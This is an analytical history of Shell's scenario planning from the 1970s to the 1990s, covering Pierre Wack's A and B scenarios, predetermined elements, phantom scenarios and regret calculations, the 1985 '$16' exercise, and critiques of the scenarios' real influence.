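Selective accessibility comes closer to an explanation because it concerns which facts come to mind. An oil executive who asks whether demand will grow by more or less than 7% a year will think of cars and factories, and probably not of an oil minister who wants his country's reserves to last. But anchoring alone does not explain how an official future can outlast the managers who first believed in it, since experimenters create an anchor in one person's mind in a few minutes.

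Status quo bias is a better explanation of what Shell's managers decided than of what they believed. Shell was expanding quickly, but expansion was the established policy, and a manager could favour it simply because it was in place, whatever he thought of the forecast.

The organisational causes best explain why an official future is shared and lasts. Budgets, half-built refineries and the need for consensus remain when a manager retires, and the successor has to work with them. The most plausible account combines all three causes: anchoring keeps the figures near the present, status quo bias favours the existing policy, and the organisation makes both hard to change. This account is an inference, because the experiments tested individuals, mostly students, and none tested a company's plans over several years.

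### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the problem is anchoring, planners can "consider the opposite" by listing reasons why the starting figure may be wrong. This should work if anchors bring only supporting facts to mind. In a 2000 study, Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car, and an anchor moved their valuations less when the experts had first given reasons against it. Planners can also change the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values with only a 10% chance of lying beyond the truth, and the group was wrong 24% of the time. A second group saw those values and estimated the chances directly, putting them at 34% on average when the true figure was 26%. So a planner who wants to know how bad things could get may do better to ask "how likely is it that demand will fall below this level?" than to ask for a range around the best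 estimate.

Changing the default, the option that takes effect if nobody acts, can counter status quo bias. Xiao and colleagues describe a natural experiment with car insurance. In Pennsylvania, drivers had a full right to sue unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. In New Jersey, drivers had to pay extra for the full right, and only 20% did. A company could likewise let its expansion programme lapse each year unless managers approve it again. This only helps if the new default is better, because people will tend to stick with that too. For retirement savings, Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest the more neutral method of showing people what several allocations would earn without marking their current one. Managers could compare investment plans this way, although they would probably recognise their own.

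Neither remedy helps much when managers already expect a crisis but their budgets and promotions depend on building. The company then has to change who makes decisions and how it funds them. It can let someone who did not approve a project decide whether to continue it, and judge managers on whether their reasoning was sound when they decided. It can also set aside money to prepare for other futures, so that a director who wants to prepare for a supply crisis does not have to take the money from a colleague's refinery.

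## How Shell's scenarios were built to break the official future

Between about 1970 and 1973, Shell's planners redesigned their scenarios three times, because each set had done too little to change what managers decided. They started from the two-by-two grid of gas supply and oil policy that Wack's team had drawn up in France. The grid gave managers no basis for choosing a strategy, but Wack says that by studying how the uncertainties affected one another, his team found that some outcomes were practically settled already and others could not happen. They also learned that they needed flexible simulation models, and specialists who could quickly work out what each alternative meant for the business.

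Wilkinson and Kupers say the two-by-two grid, which people often take for Shell's method, was never core to the company's practice. They trace its association with Shell to Peter Schwartz, who later promoted it at the consultancy Global Business Network.

### The four scenarios of 1971

In 1971 the planners in London wrote a set of scenarios for the company as a whole. Wack lists four:

- In the surprise-free scenario, demand for oil kept growing as before. The planners took it almost unchanged from the Unified Planning Machinery.
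- In the high-tax scenario, the governments of producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel in 1975, when the Tehran agreement on oil payments was due for renegotiation. Economic growth slowed, and so did demand for energy.
- In the low-growth scenario, the world economy grew only half as fast as in the surprise-free one. People cared more about leisure and their own interests, countries put up tariffs, and weak demand limited the rise in oil prices.
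- In the coal and nuclear scenario, these two fuels took business from oil.

Accounts of this set differ. Turnbull's *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022), a history that draws on Wack's papers, describes only three scenarios, and the low-growth one is not among them. Wack presented the three to fellow executives in June 1971, with little effect. Wilkinson and Kupers date the first formal round to November 1971, so the planners may have added the low-growth scenario in between.

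Wack did not expect the surprise-free scenario to come true, but he thought managers would reject a set without it. Most of them expected something like it, so they could find their own outlook among the scenarios. If every scenario had looked alien, they would probably have felt threatened and dismissed the exercise. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of Wack's two articles on scenarios, gives another reason to include it. Comparing it with the alternatives is supposed to show managers how fragile their current assumptions are.

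The drawback of including a surprise-free scenario is that managers can choose it. Wack knew this, and Shell's anniversary history quotes him as saying, "Deep in our hearts, we would all choose a scenario with no surprises." Nothing in the 1971 set stopped managers from doing so, because the surprise-free scenario was one of four and the planners had not shown that it was any less likely than the others.

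It was a good set by the usual standards, because it covered a wide range of futures and each scenario was internally consistent. But Shell's top managers could not use it. According to Wack, planners elsewhere often get the response "So what! What do I do with scenarios?" and conclude that managers can't cope with uncertainty. He rejected this explanation because Shell's managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling in places like Brazil or the North Sea, with no guarantee of finding oil. For those decisions they had geological theories, surveys, comparisons with similar rock structures, and familiar ways to spread the risk, but the scenarios came with nothing comparable.

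Suppose a refinery would earn $50 million in the surprise-free scenario and lose $30 million in the low-growth one. A manager who knows only that both are possible cannot tell whether to build it. He would also need to know what could cause the low growth, whether he would see it coming, and whether anything rules it out.

Wack called sets like this one "first-generation scenarios". They vary obvious uncertainties, such as the rate of growth or the level of tax, and help planners understand how the system works. "Decision scenarios", by contrast, should change how managers understand their business and so what they decide. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* says they describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world". Wack had two tests for them. They should leave out nothing that managers later find was important, and they should lead managers to act differently. The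 second test is not enough on its own, because a frightening but wrong scenario could pass it.

The claim that nobody could act on the 1971 scenarios may also be too strong. Jefferson connects the coal and nuclear scenario with Shell's 1973 purchase of half of a nuclear reactor business.

### Predetermined elements

The planners began by separating what was uncertain from what was already settled, to give managers something to reason with. A predetermined element is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. The rain will have major effects within two days at Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, then at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. People in Benares who hear that the rain has fallen therefore have about a week's warning.

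Oil has similar long delays. A new field takes years to develop, so a planner in 1972 could estimate the most oil the world could produce in 1975, even if nobody could say what it would cost.

Predetermined elements also let planners rule out scenarios, and the more a team knows about these elements, the more it can rule out. In the early years, according to Wilkinson and Kupers, Wack told his team to consider any scenario they could not show by logic to be implausible. He later decided that this rule left too many scenarios.

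Wack wrote that there are seldom enough predetermined elements for a single forecast, and that managers have a right to know how uncertain the rest of the future is. He also thought that most errors in studies of the future come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning. For example, a correct calculation of the river's speed will not help Benares if nobody measured the rain properly.

The Ganges example makes the idea look safer than it is, though, because rainwater has to flow downstream, while a government can change its oil policy. When planners call a government's decision predetermined, they rely on a theory of what that government wants, and that theory can be wrong.

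### Why producers would hold back

Shell's planners built their theory country by country. Iran still had plenty of oil, and the planners expected the industry to find more there than it pumped for the next five years, then pump more than it found for the five after that. The reserve-production ratio would drop rapidly in all of the 1971 scenarios. So they concluded that Iran would stop trying to expand production, try to raise prices instead, and possibly cut output. Wack did not see this as anti-Western. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," he wrote.

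Saudi Arabia had a different reason to hold back. It had enough oil, but high production would bring in more money than its government could usefully spend (planners call this limit a country's "absorptive capacity"). By the oil companies' logic, the Saudis would be producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but Shell's planners did not think any Saudi government could justify this at home. Ahmed Zaki Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, argued that leaving crude in the ground would be far more profitable than putting the proceeds in a bank, particularly as currencies kept being devalued.

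If a government sells a barrel of oil for $2 and banks the money at 5% interest, it has about $3.26 after ten years. If the Saudi government expects oil to sell for $4 by then, and pumping costs little, it earns more by waiting to sell. A government with schools and hospitals to pay for this year may have to sell anyway.

The planners then sorted the main exporters by their reserves and their capacity to absorb oil revenue. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi had ample reserves but limited capacity. Algeria, Venezuela and Indonesia could absorb the revenue but had limited reserves. Libya and Qatar were limited in both respects. Because no country had ample amounts of both, Wack concluded that none had both the oil to meet the expected growth in demand and the motive to produce it. He thought demand might have grown as in the surprise-free scenario if Indonesia, with its large population and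 enormous need for money, had had Saudi Arabia's reserves.

Iran, Iraq and Nigeria, which he put in a group of their own, are the hardest cases for this conclusion because they had a lot of oil and many people to spend the money on. In Wack's account, the planners thought Iran's reserves would not stay ample for long if it produced as much as its customers wanted. *Ghost in a Shell* conflicts with this, reporting that the planners thought Iran, like Saudi Arabia, could not absorb its revenues.

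Jefferson's criticism concerns absorptive capacity. Many people at Shell, including his non-economist colleagues on the scenario team, expected the producers to have serious trouble with their surplus revenues after the price rise. Jefferson says they had no such trouble, because they could "recycle" the money by lending or investing it abroad. If he is right, the planners treated absorptive capacity as a firmer limit than it was. His criticism does not refute Yamani, who knew that his country could invest abroad but thought keeping the oil was a better investment.

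The matrix had a commercial use too. *Ghost in a Shell* argues from the company's archives that the planners wanted to exploit the differences between producers to weaken OPEC. They might have examined these differences less carefully if they had wanted only a demand forecast.

The planners also expected demand for imported oil to grow much faster from the mid-1970s. American oil production had peaked, and natural gas, which had been covering the growth in energy demand, levelled off in 1972 because the government kept its price low. Companies were opening too few coal mines because they expected nuclear power to replace coal, but there were too few working nuclear plants as well. Imported oil had to make up the difference, and American consumption was so large that growth of even 3% or 4% a year required a great deal of it. Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year, fast enough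 to double in less than four years.

The planners also used what Wack called "soft" data. For instance, they judged that the Japanese would be especially anxious about losing their imports and would expect multinational oil companies to favour their home countries in a crisis. Such judgements about national character are hard to check, but they helped the planners think about how governments might behave in a shortage.

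### The A and B scenarios

In September 1972 Wack presented the new scenarios to Shell's top managers. People who were there remembered an "enthralling three-hour performance", according to Shell's history. He described six scenarios as a river that split into two streams, the A and B families, each with three branches.

In the A family, there was not enough oil. Most producing countries would reach the technical limit of their capacity by 1976, and the others would not want to increase output because they could not absorb the money. The planners timed the disruption for the Tehran renegotiation in 1975 and expected a substantial price increase by the end of that year. Since they regarded the disruption itself as predetermined, the three A scenarios differed only in the response:

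- In A1, private companies dealt with the shortage.
- In A2, the governments of consuming countries stepped in. Wilkinson and Kupers mention subsidies for the energy industry, limits on consumption and encouragement to save energy.
- In A3, nobody dealt with it in time. Prices spiralled upwards, and the producing governments nationalised the industry.

The planners considered this family the most likely, but they underestimated the price. According to Jefferson, the highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel, in the "Energy Crisis" scenario. The strategy+business profile of Wack says the planners warned of as much as $10. Jefferson cites the book itself, so his figure is probably the better guide to its contents, though Wack or Newland may have mentioned higher prices in conversation. Crude reached $11 within weeks of the embargo, above both figures. A manager who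 took $6.15 as the worst case would still have been badly surprised by the price, if not by the shortage.

Wack worried that the A scenarios were too far from managers' beliefs to be taken seriously. Many managers expected plenty of oil and growing sales, and could treat the disruption as one pessimistic possibility among several. He therefore added the B family of "challenge scenarios", in which there was somehow enough energy. Each set out what would have to be true for the managers' expected future to happen.

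This technique differs from including a surprise-free scenario, though both describe a world with enough oil. In 1971 the planners only extended existing trends to 1985. In the B scenarios they started from sufficient supply in 1985 and worked backwards, asking who would have to find the oil, who would have to agree to pump it, and what must not go wrong. Managers then had to defend these conditions or give up the conclusion that there would be enough oil.

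In B1, demand stayed within the available supply because the economy hardly grew for about ten years. This had looked plausible in the downturn of 1971, but by 1972 there were signs of a boom. Governments would also try to restore growth, since voters would not accept high unemployment for a decade.

In B2, the world muddled through. Producers made concessions to consumers, who had the great foresight to cut back their use of oil immediately. Wack admitted that the planners could not justify this scenario rationally. They included it because the worst outcome does not always happen and many people believe that societies change slowly. Shell later asked its operating companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios and to use B2 to check that a strategy for the shortage would not ruin them if things went unusually well.

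### The three miracles of B3

B3 was the scenario closest to the plans Shell's managers were making. In it, a great deal of oil came onto the market, and nothing important had to change. The planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario because it required three very unlikely events.

One was a miracle in exploration and production. To meet the demand forecast for 1985, the industry would need 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. The planners had already concluded that the Saudi government would not produce even 20 million. Shell's exploration and production staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30% in each oil province, but thought it very unlikely that all of them would succeed. Wack called the required output "clearly an impossibility".

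He does not say how many provinces the staff had in mind, or what figure they gave for all of them together. If each province has a 30% chance and they are independent of one another, the chance that all succeed is 0.3 multiplied by itself once for each additional province:

| Number of provinces | Chance that all have the needed reserves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% |

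The plan needed drilling to succeed in all three provinces, and with a 30% chance in each, that would happen about once in 37 attempts. A manager who looked at one province at a time might see nothing wrong with the plan, because a 30% chance is good enough to drill on.

"Independent" means that success in one province does not change the odds in another. This is fairly reasonable for the rocks, since oil under Alaska does not depend on oil under Africa, but less so for the search. Suppose there is an even chance that a new surveying technique works, and that each province has a 50% chance of success if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each province's overall chance is still 30%, but the chance that three provinces all succeed rises from 2.7% to about 6.3%. If all the provinces succeed or fail together, it is 30%. If a huge discovery in one place leads companies to stop exploring elsewhere,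 it is below 2.7%. However the provinces are linked, the chance that all of them succeed cannot be higher than the chance for the least promising one.

Another was a political miracle, in which all the major producers would have to deplete their reserves as fast as their customers wished. Countries that could not absorb the money would have to put it in the bank and watch inflation erode it. Wack called this "a kind of Western cultural imperialism", because it assumed that producers had the same priorities as consumers. He says even the most expansion-minded managers found it unconvincing.

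The remaining miracle was that nothing would go wrong. In earlier crises, spare wells had always made up for a sudden shortage. B3 left none, so it required that there be no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unexpected peak in demand. If the chance of such an event is only 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 13 years from 1972 to 1985 is about 25%.

The probabilities of the three miracles can be multiplied in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that exploration has a 2.7% chance of succeeding, that the producers then have a 20% chance of cooperating, and that if both happen, there is a 25% chance of no accident. The chance of all three is 0.027 × 0.2 × 0.25, or a little over one in a thousand. The second and third figures have to be the chances given that the earlier conditions hold, because the conditions may affect each other. For instance, producers who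 cooperate may be less likely to go to war.

This kind of arithmetic can be unfair to the expected future, because any story becomes improbable if the planner adds enough detail. B3 required certain amounts from certain regions, but Shell needed only enough oil in total. A poor result in Alaska would not have mattered if Africa had produced more than its share. A critic could also have turned the method on the A family by asking how likely it was that the disruption would come in exactly 1975. (It came two years early.)

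The planners still had the stronger case. Supply would keep up only if discoveries continued, producers kept cooperating and no accidents happened, while any one failure could disrupt it. The A family didn't depend on which failure occurred, and its broad claim would still hold if the date was wrong. The B family also tested the right assumption, because the managers' investments depended on uninterrupted supply rather than on any particular forecast for Alaska.

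Wack credits the B scenarios with winning the attention of Shell's top managers, because they "destroyed the ground many of them had chosen to stand on". The managers then decided to use scenario planning in the central offices and the larger operating companies, and to informally warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. The scenarios may not deserve all the credit, because the planners did not rely on argument alone. Turnbull describes a retreat at a monastery in Lurs, in the south of France, where Wack and Newland set out to frustrate senior executives for four or five days until the tension made them more receptive, which Turnbull calls "brainwashing".

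Wack later found the 1972 set clumsy. He wrote that six scenarios were far too many and that they lacked proper names to convey what drove each one. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, he came to prefer three scenarios, one surprise-free and two describing different worlds. But managers are tempted to choose the middle scenario when three differ only in degree, such as high, medium and low growth, and to settle on a midpoint when given an optimistic and a pessimistic one.

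### One third of the decision centres

The planners next presented the A and B scenarios to the second level of Shell's management. The meetings ran unusually long. The planners explained the forces at work in the oil market instead of presenting the usual mass of numbers, and the audience seemed to appreciate it. The planners believed they had won over a large share of these managers.

Over the following months, the planners found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios and preparing for the A family. Wack says this "came as a shock". He doesn't explain what counted as a decision centre or as acting, so the figure is best read as an informed insider's estimate. Some of the remaining managers may have had sensible reasons to wait. But the planners had treated a receptive audience as evidence that behaviour would change, and in most of the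 company it didn't.

Wack's explanation was that people make decisions using a mental model of the world, built from their own experience. He called this model the manager's "microcosm" and the real world the "macrocosm". A manager's good judgement comes from a microcosm that matches the real world well enough. A manager can find a scenario interesting, and even agree with it, but keep the same microcosm and continue making the same decisions. Wack compared scenarios that leave the microcosm unchanged to "water on a stone".

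For example, a refinery manager might accept in a meeting that oil will become scarce. When a colleague later asks whether to order another tanker, the manager looks at last year's sales, adds the usual growth and says yes. He works out how many tankers the company needs without using the scenario, even though he never rejected it.

The planners had been trying to write scenarios that would not embarrass them when compared with later events. They therefore changed their goal to getting managers to question their own model of reality and, when necessary, replace it. Wack thought this was as big a change as a company's move from selling, which tries to get rid of what the company makes, to marketing, which starts from what customers want. The planners had to find out what each manager worried about most and build the scenarios around it. They could supply good material, but the managers had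 to build the new model themselves.

This diagnosis is probably incomplete, because budgets and promotions could also have given managers a reason to keep expanding. Wack's evidence shows that many managers did not act, but not whether this was because of how they saw the world or what the company rewarded.

### The rapids

For the 1973 scenarios, the planners treated the disruption as certain because new analyses showed supply and demand becoming very tight, which producers would be able to take advantage of. They still did not know when the disruption would come, how high the price would go, or how governments and companies would react. "Our next step was to make the disruption into our surprise-free scenario," Wack wrote. The steady growth that managers had expected now needed a special explanation.

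He compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. The calm river was the traditional oil business, the rapids were the disruption, and beyond them lay a "new habitat" to which the company would have to adapt. The planners now dropped the entire B branch of scenarios. By early 1973 the economy was growing faster than at any time since the Korean War, which ruled out B1. The miracles B3 required were as unlikely as before. B2 depended on governments acting early, but after talking to several of them, the planners expected governments to react only once the crisis had begun.

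The planners gave managers three main reasons to believe in the new map:

- Other fuels could not replace oil quickly. Even a crash programme like those of wartime would deliver nothing before the 1980s. Coal and nuclear power could take over in power stations and large factories, but the producers welcomed this, because they considered it a low-value use of their oil. Replacing oil in heating was much more expensive, and in transport more expensive still.
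- Accidents were bound to happen at some point. Wack's comparison is a roof in the Philippines, where the weather is usually mild but typhoons are frequent enough that a builder has to plan for them.
- A higher price would not bring more oil onto the market for some years, and might bring less. Economists call this negative supply elasticity. If a government needs $2 billion a year, it has to sell a billion barrels at $2 each, but only half a billion at $4.

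The planners also spelled out the consequences for each part of the business. They told managers in exploration and production that Shell was about to lose most of its concessions (its rights to pump oil in other countries) and the profits that came with them. Managers in refining, transport and sales had always been able to count on demand growing faster than the economy, so if they built a refinery too early, demand caught up within a year or two. The planners told them to prepare for a low-growth industry, where such mistakes would be much more costly.

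Because countries would react differently, the planners described two "archetypes", or typical responses, one relying on market forces and the other on government intervention. They expected every country to mix the two, with West Germany leaning towards the market and France towards intervention. They also simulated an oil shock before, during and after an ordinary recession. This led them to prepare for a much more serious economic decline than they otherwise would have.

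Sources disagree about when the "rapids" appeared. Wack presents the term as part of the 1973 scenarios, which predate the embargo. *Ghost in a Shell* dates the start of work on the Rapids scenarios to 1971. But Jefferson says that a colleague, Gareth Price, coined the term and that the planners introduced it in a scenario book of October 1974. Cornelius and colleagues also date the rapids to 1974 and describe them as a framework for the period after the oil crisis. According to the *strategy+business* profile, Wack named them in 1975.

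The date matters because the image of rapids was a warning only if the planners used it before the October 1973 embargo. Jefferson was on the scenario team in October 1974 and identifies the scenario books by title and month, so the name probably does come from after the embargo. But Shell's planners had already given a clear warning in May 1973, in a paper on how developments in the oil market would affect the world economy. They said its single scenario threatened the well-being and progress of the industrialised world. According to Jefferson, the paper's writers accepted that this scenario was "an extreme assumption". Wack later claimed that the planners "knew it would happen", but some of them seem to have been less certain than he remembered.

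### Phantom scenarios and regret

Many of Shell's executives still did not want to stop building refineries and tankers during a boom. Some may have accepted that a disruption was coming but doubted that it would come soon. The planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios for these executives, though they regarded both as illusions. In one, the disruption came 5 years later than expected, and in the other, 15 years later.

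The planners chose these periods to match how long it typically took to open a new oil facility and recover its cost. With a delay of 5 years, a refinery approved in 1973 would open just as the crisis began. Only the longer delay would give it time to pay for itself. An executive who wanted to keep building therefore had to believe in the longer delay, because expecting the crisis to hold off for a few years was not enough.

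Wack says that Shell used the phantom scenarios to measure the "regret" it would feel if it prepared for a disruption that did not come for another 5 or 15 years. In decision theory, regret is the difference between what a decision earned and what the best available decision would have earned in the same circumstances. He gives no figures, but an invented example for one refinery shows how the calculation works, with all amounts in millions of dollars:

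| Disruption comes | Profit if Shell builds | Profit if Shell holds back | Regret from building | Regret from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| After 5 years | −80 | −10 | 70 | 0 |
| After 15 years | 40 | −20 | 0 | 60 |

If the disruption comes at once, Shell can abandon the half-built refinery and loses what it has spent so far. If it comes after 5 years, Shell has paid for a whole refinery it doesn't need. If Shell holds back and the boom continues, it loses customers to rivals who kept building. In this example, a manager who wants to limit the worst possible regret should hold back, because the worst regret from holding back is 60, compared with 70 from building. Slightly different figures would reverse the answer. If the manager agrees with the planners that a 15-year delay is an illusion, the last row can be ignored, and holding back is better in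 both remaining rows.

The regret calculation fairly accounted for the concerns of the scenarios' opponents by estimating the cost of preparing too early, which managers could compare with the cost of preparing too late. A manager who has to answer for lost sales will notice if a planner leaves out the cost of preparing too early and only repeats that a crisis is coming.

The planners thought only two developments could delay the disruption for long, and they ruled out both. Someone might discover reserves as large as the Middle East's in a country that could absorb the revenue, a combination they had not found in any existing producer. Or the consuming countries might seize control of the producers by political or military means.

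Shell had little time to use these scenarios before the oil embargo of October 1973. Wack says they worked because they addressed the managers' deepest concerns, but he adds that the events of that month soon convinced anyone who still had doubts, so it is hard to tell how many managers changed their minds because of the new design and how many because of the embargo.

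## What the scenarios changed at Shell

Jeremy Bentham, who became head of Shell's scenario team in 2006, told EarthSky that scenarios helped the company understand the oil price problems of the 1970s in advance and make good decisions as a result. Many accounts of scenario planning make a similar claim. There is good evidence that Shell's top managers had thought about a supply crisis before it came, but much weaker evidence that they acted on that thinking in time or did better than their rivals because of it.

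### Decisions before and after the embargo

Wilkinson and Kupers are sympathetic to the method, but they found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than its competitors, even in the 1973 crisis. According to Turnbull, other oil companies also warned governments that shortages were coming.

Wack presented the crisis scenarios to Shell's top managers in September 1972, and the embargo began 13 months later. A refinery took about five years to build, so Shell could not have completed a large project before then. It could only cancel or delay orders and spend less. According to Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business, the company began to restore everyday economies it had lost during the growth of the 1950s and 1960s. The profile does not name a refinery or tanker that Shell cancelled, or say how much it saved. By Wack's estimate, at most a third of the critical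 decision centres were preparing for a shortage.

One decision that historians can trace is Shell's decision to warn governments. Jefferson reports that Shell's chairman, Sir David Barran, discussed some of the scenario work with the British prime minister in late 1971. In October 1973, Wack and his colleagues were visiting the governments of oil-consuming countries to persuade them that a crisis was likely.

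The planners also influenced investment. Jimmy Davidson, Shell's former head of planning, recalled that Newland's work "resulted directly" in the company's investments in coal and nuclear power. The best-documented of these investments was Shell's purchase in 1973 of half of Gulf General Atomics, which had designed a new type of gas-cooled reactor. Shell sold its share back to Gulf in 1981, having concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Jefferson says some people saw clear warnings about nuclear power's long construction times as early as 1971. A scenario had encouraged this costly investment, although Kleiner suggests that scenarios might have saved Shell from some extremely costly ones in the 1970s and 1980s.

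Jefferson's examples of useful influence come from after the embargo. In his experience, the scenario team mostly discouraged heavy investment. In 1975 Shell's chemicals business considered a major expansion because sales were recovering. He persuaded its planners that customers were only refilling their stocks. A factory that uses 100 tonnes of a chemical a month may order 120 while it rebuilds its stock, but its orders will then fall back to 100. In 1981 senior managers wanted Shell's refining planners to make a case for expansion, and Jefferson used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk them out of it. These are the most specific cases of scenarios changing what Shell built, but the evidence for them is Jefferson's own account.

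Shell anticipated a shortage, but its operating companies underestimated how hard the crisis would hit the economy. When Jefferson joined the company in January 1974, he already thought the growth and inflation estimates in circulation were too optimistic.

### Shell's rank among the oil companies

According to Kleiner, *Forbes* called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the oil industry in the late 1960s because its finances were weak. Shell and Exxon later became the industry's two breakout leaders. Kleiner credits the energy crisis scenarios with helping Shell prosper more than its rivals, but he gives no profit figures and does not separate the scenarios' effect from other causes.

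Exxon's success weakens this explanation, since Kleiner does not credit scenarios for it. Luck could also have played a part. If two of the seven largest oil companies were going to pull ahead for reasons unrelated to planning, Shell had a 2 in 7 chance of being one of them. Higher profits alone would not show that Shell had prepared well, because the price rise brought very high profits to oil companies generally. Companies also differed in where their crude came from and how much they stood to lose when producing countries took over their oil fields.

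A better test would compare companies that used scenarios with similar companies that did not. Shell could have compared its own decision centres, since some prepared for a shortage and most did not, but Wack does not report how the two groups fared.

Fosbrook's dissertation, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), calls the link between scenarios and Shell's financial success questionable. Fosbrook argues that business publishers and journalists built Wack's reputation as a visionary, and that later writers, including academic critics, relied heavily on Wack's and Kleiner's articles. If so, the books that repeat the story add little evidence for it. Turnbull welcomes this sceptical account but argues that Wack's papers show his work did influence the company. Both can be right, because scenarios can change what managers discuss and tell governments without making the company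 richer.

Wilkinson and Kupers similarly think that scenarios about a particular project or country have directly improved Shell's decisions, while global scenarios, like those of 1972, have done so only indirectly. The most defensible version of the 1973 claim is therefore that the scenarios helped Shell's senior managers make sense of the embargo sooner. That may have been valuable, but it is a smaller achievement than the one in the legend.

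### The $16 exercise

Shell's planners had a more concrete success in 1985. The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* describes it, drawing on the recollections of Arie de Geus, a former director of planning at Shell. Oil cost $28 a barrel and was rising. The planners asked the company's top managers to imagine that it was April 1986 and the price had fallen to $16, which de Geus recalls was "the end of the world to oil people". They asked what the managers, their competitors and their governments would do in that case, not whether the price would fall.

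After these discussions, Shell assigned 150 engineers to design a cheaper oil platform. By April 1986 the price of oil was $10 a barrel. While other companies announced layoffs and cut investments, Shell announced two new oil fields in the North Sea. It also gave its operating companies more freedom to adapt to local conditions, while competitors tightened central control.

An invented example shows why a cheaper platform was a good response. A field that produces oil at $20 a barrel earns $8 a barrel when oil sells for $28 and loses $4 when it sells for $16. With a design that cuts the production cost to $12, the field makes a profit at both prices. Managers could therefore approve the work without believing that the price would fall. In 1972, by contrast, the planners had asked managers to stop building refineries during a boom, which would have lost Shell business if the planners were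 wrong.

The exercise probably does not explain everything Shell did in 1986. New offshore fields take years to plan, so Shell must have been working on these two well before the meeting. The scenario also understated the change, as the January 1973 scenario book had. In the example above, even the cheaper platform would lose money at $10.

Accounts also differ on how early Shell's planners foresaw the fall in oil prices. Cornelius and colleagues report that the 1982 and 1984 scenarios included a sharp drop, to $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987 in the 1984 set. Newland reportedly recited "Humpty Dumpty" to the managing directors in 1982 to describe what would happen to OPEC. But Jefferson lists the price collapse among the developments the scenario team failed to focus on in time. He may be applying a stricter standard, since a scenario he wrote for Shell's European business in November 1979 already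 included an eventual fall. A warning in 1982 came too late for projects that managers had approved when prices were at their peak.

### Neglect in the 1980s and Brent Spar

Despite this success, Wilkinson and Kupers say that Shell's top managers largely ignored the team's scenarios of global growth and shifts in power in the 1980s. Some blamed the planners for not listening to executives, others for writing too much about the world and too little about energy and Shell. The planners and managers also disagreed about the past. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, by the 1980s the planners no longer thought the industry had come through the oil crises successfully.

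The $16 exercise had avoided these problems by giving managers a price that mattered to every oil field they ran and asking what they would do. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the scenario team in 1988, tried to make the global scenarios more relevant by interviewing Shell's leaders about their concerns. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent his first six months on more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each. Wilkinson and Kupers think the interviews worked, because executives have rarely dismissed scenarios as irrelevant since then. But they also mention that executives have sometimes asked for rewrites. If planners fit their scenarios too closely to what executives already worry about, they may leave out what executives have not thought of.

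In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy in the North Sea, by sinking it. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy, drivers in Germany boycotted Shell's petrol stations, and the company gave up the plan. Kleiner thinks the scenarios might have helped Shell avoid the damage. The planners had studied this kind of risk. *Ghost in a Shell* quotes a 1979 planning document on large industrial projects which says that modern society places many constraints on managers and that public participation, "like decolonization, is irreversible". The document advised involving people early. It is unclear whether anyone responsible for the Brent Spar 16 years later had read this advice. Even someone who had read it and agreed might not have seen that such a general warning applied to the buoy.

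### Scenarios as persuasion

*Ghost in a Shell*, a paper in *Business History Review*, argues that Shell used its scenarios more to answer two groups who described oil as a limited resource than to prepare managers. In the early 1970s, OPEC wanted the price of oil to reflect the fact that it would run out. In 1972, the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and business leaders, published *The Limits to Growth*, which warned that finite resources would constrain economic growth. According to the paper, Shell responded with scenarios of a future led by multinational companies, in which innovation overcame such limits.

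The article's main evidence is a recurring contrast in the scenarios between a harmonious world of free trade and growth, such as "Belle Epoque", and a world of conflict and state control, such as the "World of Internal Contradictions". According to a set of scenarios for the Netherlands, it was in Shell's interest to help replace the rejection of growth with a "constructive and reasonable attitude".

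Turnbull's account of Shell's dealings with the British government supports part of this argument. In a May 1973 paper on the oil market, Shell recommended that consuming countries waste less energy. Turnbull argues that the company wanted its customers to buy less oil because this would weaken the threat of nationalisation. The advice served Shell's interests, but it was also sensible for a country about to run short of oil.

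There are good objections to the stronger version of the argument. The planners told Shell's managers that the company would lose most of its oil concessions and that its markets would grow slowly, which they would be unlikely to do if they were promoting a flattering future. According to Jefferson, most of the scenario team also thought the World of Internal Contradictions more realistic than Belle Epoque. Shell began publishing its global scenarios only in 1992, so the earlier books could not have done much to change public opinion directly. But the scenarios did reach officials. When Jefferson and a colleague visited the US Federal Energy Agency in March 1975, it assembled nearly 250 people within about four hours to hear them.

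The planners probably used the same scenarios to prepare managers and to influence governments. These uses conflict because a planner testing a company's expectations must be willing to find them wrong, while someone promoting a future has already decided which one the audience should prefer. Wilkinson and Kupers say that Shell generally avoided favouring one scenario and saw the danger in offering a good future and a bad one, since people would learn nothing from the good one and would not want to explore the bad one.

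### How scenarios become a new official future

Even scenarios that planners write in good faith can become expectations. By the mid-1970s Shell usually offered managers three scenarios, and managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess, which in effect turned the set back into a single forecast. From 1989 the team normally wrote two, which removed the middle option and made the scenarios easier to remember. Wilkinson and Kupers warn that people also cling to scenarios once they become familiar, and they recommend continuing to write new ones.

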